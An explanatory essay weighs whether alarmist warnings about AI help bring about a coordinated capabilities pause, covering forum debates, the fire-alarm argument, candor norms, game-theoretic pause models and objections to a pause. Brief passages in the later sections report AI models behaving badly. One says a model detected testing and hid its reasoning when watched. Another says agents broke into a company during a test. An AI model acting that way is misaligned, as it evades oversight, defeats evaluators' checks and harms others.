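# Does raising the alarm about AI help bring about a pause?

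## What it means to raise the alarm about AI, and the dispute over it

Raising the alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) means warning people that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, in terms meant to make them feel that the danger is grave and near. Some people who fear AI recommend this strategy because they expect a frightened public to press governments and AI companies into pausing the most advanced work, so that researchers have time to learn how to keep advanced AI under control. Others share the fear but reject the strategy, because they expect alarm to discredit the people who raise it, provoke their opponents, or exhaust the researchers whose work the pause is supposed to protect.

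A small version of this disagreement took place on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. On 16 March 2023, Kaj Sotala posted a video there of himself being calm, in Finnish with English subtitles. He had the impression that many readers were badly frightened, and he thought social contagion explained this at least as much as any assessment of the facts. Frightened people write about their fear, while calm people often feel no need to post, so a reader who meets the community only online sees mostly distress. Sotala thought the same reader would notice how many of the others were calm if they were all in a room together.

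One reader, who lived alone in Sweden and had felt stressed about AI for days, thanked him. Another disagreed outright, and argued that the best way to make extinction less likely was to have more people "freak out as fast as possible". He or she also asked what a journalist would conclude if people on an AI forum were found sharing calmness videos. A further reply accepted that the mainstream might need shaking out of its complacency, but suggested that there was a "sweet spot" of alarm, which many on LessWrong had already passed. Ideally, it said, people would get scared once, when they realized that AI mattered, shift more of their attention to it, and then calm down enough to think.

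These positions are closer than they seem, because Sotala was talking about a forum that discusses AI constantly and his critic about a public that mostly did not. The "sweet spot" reply also depends on a distinction between acute alarm, a short period of fear that redirects attention and then subsides, and chronic alarm, fear that continues for months or years. In theory, the case for alarm as a strategy needs only acute alarm. It is less clear whether a campaign can produce acute alarm without chronic alarm, given how lasting stress may affect people.

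The strategy aims for a capabilities pause, meaning a halt or cap on making the most advanced AI systems more capable while safety work continues. Most advocates want a coordinated pause, in which all the leading developers, or the states that govern them, stop together, because each developer's willingness to stop depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Five features of a warning

People who argue about whether a warning is "alarmist" are often arguing about different parts of it. A warning has a severity (how bad the harm would be), a probability, a nearness in time, an emotional tone, and a requested action. A speaker can change any one of these without changing the others. Suppose a speaker believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and wants governments to cap the training of the largest systems. She could write any of the following.

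| Version | Wording | Difference from what she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "There is about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Governments should agree to cap the training of the largest systems." | None |
| Frightening | "Think of your daughter. There is about a one in ten chance that within ten years AI kills her, and you, and everyone you have ever loved. Governments should agree to cap the training of the largest systems." | None; only the tone differs from the plain version |
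| Exaggerated | "AI will probably kill everyone within three years. Governments should agree to cap the training of the largest systems." | Higher probability and an earlier date, in a flat tone |

The frightening version is an example of alarmist framing, which means presenting a danger in a way that stresses its severity, nearness and emotional weight. It does not exaggerate, which would mean stating the danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the speaker believes. The exaggerated version does so with almost no emotional language. Exaggeration also differs from error, so someone who sincerely expects extinction within three years does not exaggerate by saying so, even if the forecast turns out to be badly wrong.

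Real warnings show the same separation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but the outcome he describes is vaguer and could include disasters well short of extinction. The article gives no date for either outcome. Readers can therefore tell little from the percentages alone about which man is more worried.

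The tone of a warning can also differ from the probability behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, writes in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* that when journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he usually tells them he has "a great distaste for drama". He gives an extreme warning without the emotion that his listeners expect. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* describes a similar lack of emotion in someone who hears such warnings and thinks the risk is small. The writer accepts a 25% chance of doom for the sake of discussion, which means billions of expected deaths, but still cannot feel that the world is doomed. An audience may likewise accept the number in a plain warning and feel nothing, and alarmist framing is supposed to make them feel the danger.

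The requested action is the part of a warning that speakers most easily leave out. A writer for Fortune (2026) complained that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, named no project to shut down, no legislation to pass and no leader who should resign. That complaint would stand whether or not Coxon was right about the danger. Speakers can also rule out extreme actions, even when they warn of the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but *Are you saying we should panic?* (If Anyone Builds It), a page on the book's website, rejects violent outbursts on the ground that they would make things worse.

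### The fire-alarm dispute

Sotala worried that fear spreads too easily. In 2017 Yudkowsky had argued nearly the reverse, that people hide their fear from one another and will keep hiding it until it is too late. He claimed that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In a reply, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) quotes his reasoning at length before disputing it.

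Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room and then let in what looked like smoke through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three students. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in over 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Of the students who sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% reported it.

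Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky about something that may not be an emergency. People act calm while they check how others are reacting, and everyone takes the others' calm as evidence of safety. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In his view, a fire alarm works because it creates common knowledge, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone knows that it is ringing and that everyone else knows, so they can leave without losing face. He then argued that there will be no development in AI after which people can openly fear AGI without embarrassment, so those who are waiting for one will wait until AGI arrives. Since he attributed their inaction to social psychology rather than to a judgment about the risk, he concluded that they should act on the evidence they already have.

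Grace accepts much of this, tentatively including what she calls the fear shame hypothesis, that people are less cautious in public because they expect to be judged for being afraid. But she disputes that they need an alarm to overcome this. She points out that literal fire alarms often fail to get anyone to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rings, and people who are with others stay in their seats. In another film, people who hear an alarm grow more and more nervous as they wait for someone to tell them what to do. The theory depends on common knowledge, which is fragile. If everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others regard leaving as respectable.

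In Grace's view, an alarm gives people something to point to. If a bell is ringing, a person who gets up can cite it when his friends laugh, instead of having to defend his own judgment about a smell. This help comes in degrees. In 2021 somebody worried about AI could already cite GPT-3, a language model that wrote surprisingly fluent text, or a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Grace also looked at other dangers that people came to take seriously, including climate change, the ozone hole and recombinant DNA, and found no single moment at which worry became acceptable. Concern grew as evidence accumulated, discussion escalated and some people spoke early despite the embarrassment.

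Grace's evidence about literal alarms has a weakness. The filmed rerun, at least in the footage she had, shows one unsuspecting person among actors whose job was to ignore the danger. It shows that an alarm can fail when everyone else stays calm, but it is weaker evidence about the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, where everyone in the room is privately worried and looking for an excuse to leave. One reader of her essay objected that natural fire alarms may well be rare, but that this could be the problem, given how badly societies handled COVID-19, Chernobyl and global warming without one. Grace had conceded part of this in advance, writing that the usual process is not hopeless but does not look obviously up to the challenge.

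The years since then fit her picture somewhat better. As Grace reads him, Yudkowsky expected the public reluctance to continue largely unchanged until AGI. Instead, some of the best-known people in the field now publicly estimate the chance of catastrophe, though no single event made it acceptable to do so. People are still penalized for speaking, but in a different way. Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, posted about extinction in September 2026, many people treated the post as a communications blunder or as "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock-market listing. These critics questioned his competence or his company's motives rather than accusing him of timidity, and a speaker cannot remove those doubts just by being brave.

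The two views differ in practice on what an early warning can achieve. If people become concerned only when everyone does at once, one person raising the alarm does little. If concern spreads gradually, each person who speaks makes it slightly easier for the next. Sotala's observation complicates this, because reading other people's reactions can make people either too calm or too alarmed. People in the smoky room see each other's calm but not their worry, while people on a forum see fear but not calm, because fear is what people post. A warning may therefore correct a bias in one setting and worsen the opposite bias in another.

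### What an assessment by consequences must count

Judging alarm by its consequences requires an estimate of four things: how much it changes the chance of a pause, what a pause would be worth, what it does to the credibility of the people who raise it, and what it costs the people it frightens. In rough form:

net value = (change in the chance of a pause × value of a pause) − loss of credibility − cost to the people alarmed

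Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 10% and that a coordinated pause would halve it. A pause would then raise the chance of survival by five percentage points. A campaign that makes a pause two percentage points more likely would raise the chance of survival by 0.02 × 0.05, or a tenth of a percentage point, which in a world of eight billion people equals eight million expected lives. Many advocates of alarm are impatient with complaints about distress because some sleepless nights among forum readers seem trivial compared with that figure. But if a campaign provokes a backlash and makes a pause two points less likely, the expected loss is also eight million lives. Campaigners can't infer from the size of the danger which effect they will have.

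A pause is worth little if the danger is small, so its value depends on whether the warning is true. Whether the warning makes a pause more likely depends instead on how audiences, companies and governments react, so a warning can backfire even if it is true, or succeed even if it is false. A speaker whom people stop believing will also have less influence when the danger is closer. The distress that warnings cause matters in itself, and it also matters indirectly if it makes safety researchers worse at their work. Most people who doubt the value of alarm are not proposing silence, so alarmist framing should be judged by how much more it achieves than a plain statement of the same danger.

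### Whether one may hide one's view

Some people think this calculation should not settle what a speaker says about the danger, because people should state their real views whatever the effect. Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner against the race to build AGI, and his co-author Gabe make this argument most bluntly. They had talked about a moratorium with investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community. They report that too many of these people thought stopping AGI would be good but infeasible, and that they should therefore argue for something feasible. These people believed that anyone who voiced a belief or proposal that sounded too extreme would lose influence over the feasible measures, so they should be tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

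Leahy and Gabe answer that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, regardless of intention. They also think it fails as a strategy. The Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as respectable, depends on what respected people are willing to say, so those who keep quiet because a position sounds extreme help to keep it extreme. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to tie the development of more powerful models to safety measures. They claim that many safety advocates loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that in a saner world all progress toward AGI would stop. As a result, Leahy and Gabe write, they have often heard that theirs is a minority view. The experts' silence misleads others, as the bystanders' calm did in the smoky room. But Leahy and Gabe also think people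 should be honest even if, by their own estimate, honesty raises the chance of doom.

One reader of the essay objected that withholding an opinion may be misleading but is not what most people mean by lying, and that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, so long as she does not misrepresent her preference elsewhere. Another reader, with experience in animal advocacy, thought no social movement would have got far without compromise. A third asked whether most people at the criticized organizations actually held the belief they were accused of hiding. This question is the hardest for Leahy and Gabe to answer, because their evidence comes largely from private conversations that nobody else can check. A norm of this kind could also lead people to treat honest disagreement as concealment.

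The minimum-wage example narrows the dispute to what people say when asked directly. A commenter sympathetic to Leahy pointed to a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned the question toward jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, remarked that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission, assuming that Altman's worst fear was still extinction. A defender of tactical speech could call it a true statement in terms senators could use.

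*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* sides with Leahy, mainly on grounds of effectiveness. It argues that timid communication is useless at best because it doesn't direct attention to the real problem. The evidence offered is thin, since it consists of one person's surprise at one set of endorsements. A friend of the writer who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, said the endorsements for a forthcoming book on AI danger were "slightly breaking" their model of what was respectable to say. The essay concedes that earlier evidence had fit both the writer's view and the friend's.

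A duty of candor also limits the people who want more alarm. A speaker who believes the risk is 10% may not hide it, but she may not call it 90% either. One commenter under Sotala's post came close to recommending that kind of exaggeration when he wanted a 1% chance of doom treated like a 99% chance. Candor mostly leaves the tone open. The speaker in the table above may choose the plain or the frightening version, whichever works better, but she may not use the exaggerated one even if it works best.

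## How alarm is supposed to lead to a pause, and the objections

For alarm to produce a pause, five things have to happen:

1. A warning makes people think the danger is greater than they had believed.
2. The danger gains salience, which means that people rank it higher among the things they care about.
3. Developers and governments learn that their rivals are worried too.
4. They agree to stop together, and each can check that the others have stopped.
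5. Researchers use the time to make advanced AI safer.

Many people already say they are worried about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from a charity that gives career advice, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Another warning may add little to that worry, especially if listeners distrust the speaker.

Making AI a priority for voters is harder than making them worry about it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on rents and hospitals, and politicians pay attention to the vote. People who believe that nobody can stop technological progress also have little reason to demand that anyone try.

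More public attention could also do harm. During a week-long debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, one contributor who favored a later pause opposed campaigning for one among the general public. This contributor thought that any issue big enough to put real pressure on governments would also be controversial, and that politicians might then deadlock over measures they would otherwise have passed quietly. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks such fears treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be rash to wake. The fear of deadlock seems more reasonable for technical rules than for a pause. Governments can pass reporting requirements without much public attention, but they are unlikely to halt the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies unless voters want it.

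Alarm could set off a preference cascade, a rapid shift in which people who had kept a view private start voicing it because they see others do so. If executives and ministers are secretly afraid, a cascade would show each of them that the others are afraid too. But a company that knows its rival is afraid may still not know whether the rival will stop. 80,000 Hours describes an industry in which nobody wants to slow down first, because every week of delay lets competitors win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A frightened company might even race harder if it thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

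Someone also has to write the agreement. In *robo's Shortform* on LessWrong, robo (2024) complained that people worried about AI had no plan for when 40% of the public shared their fear. Almost every post on the forum, robo argued, analyzed AI systems, and almost none considered what governments could do with that much support.

This gap matters because a bad law may fill it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 LessWrong post, records a conversation between an advocate of pausing and antra, an alignment researcher at Anima Labs, which left the advocate warier of a pause. antra expected professional politicians, who are good at exploiting fear, to take over any careful plan at the moment it mattered and turn it into whatever suited them. Even on optimistic assumptions, antra saw a 50% chance that an incident would lead to a bad law that permanently damaged the prospects for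 alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The advocate proposed drafting the legislation before the incident. That would help, but legislators could still rewrite the draft in a panic.

Finally, alarm may undermine the safety work that a pause is meant to allow. The 2023 contributor who opposed public campaigning gave this as the main reason. A company under public pressure does safety work that looks good to the public rather than the best technical work, which is detailed and hard to explain. At the extreme, it replaces its safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. This objection is weaker if the public asks for a halt rather than for safer companies, because outsiders can tell whether a company has stopped training larger models more easily than they can judge its research.

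antra argued that a pause needs every one of these things to go right, whereas a critic needs to be right about only one weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps has a 70% chance of success. If the steps are independent, all five succeed only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A commenter replied that the successes go together, since a world serious enough to agree to a pause would also be more likely to enforce it. If success at one step guaranteed success at the rest, the figure would be 70%.

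Even a 17% chance of success could justify a campaign if failure were harmless. A warning that nobody heeds does little damage beyond making the people who gave it less credible. But if governments agree to a pause and cannot check whether everyone is complying, they may hand the lead to whoever cheats.

### What the parties would agree to

Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about what "pause" meant, but *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, found some agreement on what a successful coordinated pause would involve. Participating governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They would leave smaller models and new uses of existing ones alone, or put them under a regulator like the one that approves medicines. They would enforce the ban at home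 by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries outside the agreement and applying the same diplomatic pressure that supports other treaties.

A fixed limit on computing power would weaken over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of chips. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and it would cover more machines and become harder to enforce.

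Some participants preferred a conditional pause, which starts only when tests show that an AI system has reached a dangerous level of ability. One proposed trigger was a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. If a model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop until the developer could show that the associated risks would not arise. A conditional pause would not require anyone to give up what they are already doing, and most people accept the principle behind it, that nobody should build a very dangerous system.

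Another kind of conditional promise is to stop if rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that this is easier to obtain than an unconditional pause, even though it requires nothing of the company unless its rivals act. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

### A game between two developers

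A small example with invented numbers illustrates how much alarm can do by itself. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race. Each values winning at 10, a shared result after a joint pause at 6, and falling behind at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. If anyone races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and lowers each developer's payoff by 20. The table gives one developer's expected payoff for two values of p.

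| This developer's choice | Other pauses, p = 0.1 | Other races, p = 0.1 | Other pauses, p = 0.4 | Other races, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 6 | −2 | 6 | −8 |
| Race | 8 | 3 | 2 | −3 |

At p = 0.1, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 3 each, although a joint pause would have given them 6 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for any p below 0.2. At 0.2, beating a rival who has paused is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as a joint pause.

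When p is above 0.2, the developers are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it is confident enough that the other will. At p = 0.4, a developer whose rival pauses gets 6 by pausing and only 2 by racing. But if the rival races, the developer does worse by pausing, because it gives up its chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

The confidence needed can be worked out exactly. Let q be the chance that the other developer pauses.

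expected payoff from pausing = 6q − 20p(1 − q)

expected payoff from racing = 10q + 5(1 − q) − 20p

Pausing is at least as good as racing when q ≥ 5/(1 + 20p). At p = 0.4 the developer must think its rival at least 56% likely to pause, and at p = 0.6 at least 38% likely. Even if catastrophe were certain, the threshold would be 24%, because a developer gains nothing by pausing if it expects its rival to race anyway. Alarm therefore reduces how confident a developer must be that its rival will pause, but the developer still needs some confidence.

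Monitoring can also lower the confidence needed to pause. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheat early, so that a developer who had paused could resume and expect a payoff of 4 instead of 0, before counting the risk of catastrophe. If nothing else changes, the confidence needed at p = 0.4 falls from 56% to 20%. Alarm alone could not lower it that far, because p would have to exceed 1.

Alarm can also make a pause less likely. A developer warned that AI could overpower humanity also learns how much power it would have if it kept control. If this raises the value of winning from 10 to 20, racing against a developer who has paused is worth 20 − 20p, which exceeds 6 until p reaches 0.7. A campaign that raised p from 0.1 to 0.6 and doubled the value of winning would leave both developers racing, for the same reason as before.

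How a warning affects the prize depends on its content. Describing advanced AI as a weapon that the wrong country might get first raises the prize more than it raises p. Warning that nobody could control the system does the opposite, because it implies that there is no prize to win.

### Why two states might choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a richer model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* to argue that a moratorium on artificial superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

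In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and one of them may have a lead. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes the risk from its own win but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W is therefore the winner's advantage, and when W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is.

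The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but that in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of a comparably bad outcome at 10% or more.

They derive two thresholds for C. A state should pause alongside a rival who pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and should pause even against a rival who races if

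C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. B is the boost in speed from racing, equal to 0.15/σ, where σ measures uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ really measures how far luck decides the race. With two evenly matched states (L = 0.5), the formulas give these values:

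| Conditions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two states that put C below 1.6 will race. If they put it between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which the paper calls the Trust world. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, so trust no longer matters.

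That last result has no counterpart in the two-developer game, where a developer never gains by pausing alone because one racer is enough to create the full risk. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe, so pausing alone cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%. Which assumption is better depends on whether the winner can stop everyone else. Roussel and colleagues concede that a state that lost the race might go on to build its own superintelligence, in which case the careful winner would not have removed the danger.

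A lead makes agreement harder in one respect. If the stronger state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning a contest on equal terms, and the other conditions are those of the first row, it will pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The weaker state will not pause until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it. Alarm that frightens only the stronger state could produce this situation.

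The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of the problem. It assumes that a pause removes all risk, so it takes for granted that the extra time will be enough for safety work to succeed. It has only two players, and its authors expect that adding players would narrow the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. It also treats each country as a single rational actor, although a president facing an election may care more about this year's growth.

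Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite experts' public warnings, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety of October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit the following month. This evidence shows that alarm can reach governments, but it shows much less about C, which compares the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of winning. A government can become both more afraid of superintelligence and more eager to have it. The order required companies to share safety test results but did not require them to stop anything, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The paper concludes only that a moratorium may be closer to states' interests than people commonly assume.

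### Rivals would continue

Some critics think a pause would be a mistake even if alarm could produce one. The commonest objection is that others would carry on. One opponent in the 2023 debate thought a global agreement highly unlikely, because each country could gain enormously by refusing to sign or by cheating. Companies in countries that paused might then train models secretly on rented machines abroad, and the least cautious researchers would move to wherever the work was still legal. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, applies the argument to companies. Careful developers can afford costly precautions only while they have a lead, and if they paused, riskier companies would catch up. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.)

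This is a strong objection to a unilateral stop. A coordinated pause is meant to answer it, but antra thinks such a pause would not hold, and expects someone to defect from any restriction on training new AI systems within three or four years. In antra's view, covert AI is more useful than other covert weapons, because a country gets little from a secret nuclear arsenal until it reveals it but can benefit from a secret AI system every day. antra also thinks a threat of real regulation would scatter the world's untracked chips into a black market.

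Commenters on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argued that nobody can hide a data center that draws several gigawatts, and that very few organizations have enough chips to work at the frontier. One guessed that authorities could track about a hundred times more computing power than they could not track. antra replied that research into more efficient methods needs only billions of dollars and "many megawatts", which a state or a rich company could conceal. antra argued that few people do this research now because they assume they can't catch up with the leading companies, and that a pause would change that and draw in talented people. A commenter responded that companies already pursue such methods when it is profitable, but accepted that monitoring would have to expand as the methods improved.

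Nobody in this exchange had measurements, so the estimates on both sides are guesses. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since both expect large training runs to be easy to find and small-scale research to be hard to find. This implies that a pause would work well at first and less well each year, which supports a pause of limited length with a definite use for the time. An imperfect agreement could still be worth having, because a secret laboratory with a fraction of the chips would usually progress more slowly than today's largest companies.

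antra's opposition also rests partly on values. antra sees good in futures where a diversity of sentient life flourishes, even if humans have lost power, and hopes for a fast transfer of power to benevolent AI systems or combinations of humans and AI. Someone who regards human disempowerment as a catastrophe could accept everything antra says about smuggled chips and still want the pause.

### Progress would jump when the pause ended

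A second objection is that AI models would improve too suddenly once a pause ended. The 2023 opponent noted that the computing power available for a given price had doubled about every two and a half years. If chip makers kept improving their products at that rate during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and their models would improve so quickly that there would be little time to notice and fix problems. The opponent thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe came from such jumps.

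The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the same rate of improvement, one year would make computing about 1.3 times cheaper and two years about 1.7 times. Those are small steps for an industry that routinely spends far more on each new model than on the last. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. The opponent answered that even a gradual release would be faster than ordinary progress, and that politicians were unlikely to follow a careful schedule. Governments could restrict chip development as well, but chips have so many other uses that this would meet much more resistance.

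So the objection applies mainly to long pauses that don't restrict hardware. It is also hard to reconcile with the fear that a pause would ruin the AI industry. If investors left the field, developers would not have the money to buy the cheaper computing power when the pause ended.

### Safety research needs frontier models

The 2023 opponent also argued that researchers learn how to make AI safe by testing their ideas on real systems and seeing what fails. A pause would have restricted them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which the opponent considered already well aligned. Before 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, and the opponent thought they spent those years on theories that later proved useless or misleading.

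But a capabilities pause would leave existing models available. Researchers could keep running experiments up to a capability limit, which would be much higher now than in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Researchers no longer have to wait for more capable models to study dangerous misbehavior.

A more important question is whether a method that works on one generation of models also works on the next. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argued that a pause helps if it does, because researchers can sort good methods from bad ones without pressure to release a product, but that otherwise humanity is in severe trouble with or without a pause. The commenter did not know whether several years of experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would have produced methods that prevented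 the Hugging Face attack.

Putting the problem this way suggests an experiment. Researchers could develop safety methods using only an old model, then test them on a newer one. Good results would strengthen the case for a pause, though they could not show that the methods would work on a model far more capable than any that exists.

Another commenter expected alignment to fail eventually and supported a pause anyway. If everyone is going to die, a ten-year delay would give eight billion people ten more years each, or 80 billion years of human life. On this view, a pause would be worthwhile even if it produced no useful safety research. It would still need to hold for ten years, which antra considers impossible.

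### A pause would come too early

Many people who want a pause think it should come later. They reason that the world may accept only one pause, and that researchers would have the best models to study if it came shortly before the most dangerous systems arrived. The public might also lose patience with safety measures if governments paused AI early and nothing terrible happened. These reasons form the main argument for a conditional pause, along with the expectation that support for stopping will grow as the evidence of danger becomes clearer.

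Waiting is risky because treaties usually take years to negotiate, so governments that start when the danger is obvious may finish too late. AI also becomes more commercially valuable as it approaches human ability, and companies will then have more to lose by stopping and more money to resist with. A conditional pause also depends on the reliability of the tests that trigger it. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An agreement could require a halt whenever tests are inconclusive, but that would make the pause start sooner and lose some of the support that made a conditional pause attractive.

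People also disagree about whether an early pause would make the world more or less willing to pause again later. Some advocates of an immediate pause think it would build the institutions needed for a later one and show people that governments can control technology. Skeptics point to COVID-19, when governments learned a good deal from the first lockdowns but opposition to lockdowns also had time to organize. A pause on training new models might provoke less backlash, because people could keep using the AI they already had and ordinary life would be disrupted far less than in a lockdown. One commenter on LessWrong thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them, which seems fair given how thin the evidence is.

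Grace thinks most of this caution gets the stakes wrong. She thinks too much regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little, and she expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, which would be a similarly small harm. Her argument is sound if delay is the only harm an early pause does. It is weaker if an early pause makes a later one less likely, because acting too soon could then lead to too little regulation when it matters. It is also weaker if a rule slows careful companies and leaves careless ones alone.

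The timing also matters less to people who think the danger is close. *We're not ready*, a 2023 post, put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10% and said even decades might not be enough to prepare. It favored an immediate worldwide pause but was less sure about a partial one. A universal pause that starts too early only loses time, but a partial one also shrinks the lead that careful developers hold.

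### A pause would never end

The last objection is that governments would not restart AI development once they had stopped it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett, divides past moratoriums on technology into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The short ones include the voluntary 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 halt to gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Barnett thought an indefinite AI pause was somewhat plausible and would probably do more harm than good. Others in the debate feared that enforcing one for decades, as computers became cheaper, would require a worldwide surveillance state.

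wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives the objection an economic form. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from rapidly growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would probably end both, and progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, so even a small chance of permanent stagnation weighs heavily against a pause.

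Grace finds this fear bizarre and compares it to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. She also sees no reason to trust the present generation with the decision more than later ones.

Her reply works better against the idea that people would lose interest than against political obstacles. A regulator that is blamed for every accident, but gets no credit when benefits arrive sooner, has reason to keep refusing approval. A LessWrong commenter thought this had happened with nuclear power. antra likewise thinks ending a pause would be almost impossible politically, and adds that rational actors would foresee this and have less reason to comply from the start.

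Still, both kinds of moratorium in Barnett's essay have happened, and the terms of an agreement could affect which kind an AI pause became. If the pause expired after two years unless the parties renewed it, the burden would fall on those who wanted to extend it. The parties could also agree in advance on what evidence would allow training to resume. Campaigners who rely on alarm have a particular reason to write such terms early, because a frightened public is unlikely to insist on a date for resuming.

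## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within eleven weeks, people who feared what might follow it had issued three public warnings. The warnings differed widely in the extent of their demands and in how frightening they sounded.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The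 letter's most alarming passage is a series of questions about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But the letter never uses the word "extinction", and it ends by looking forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have.

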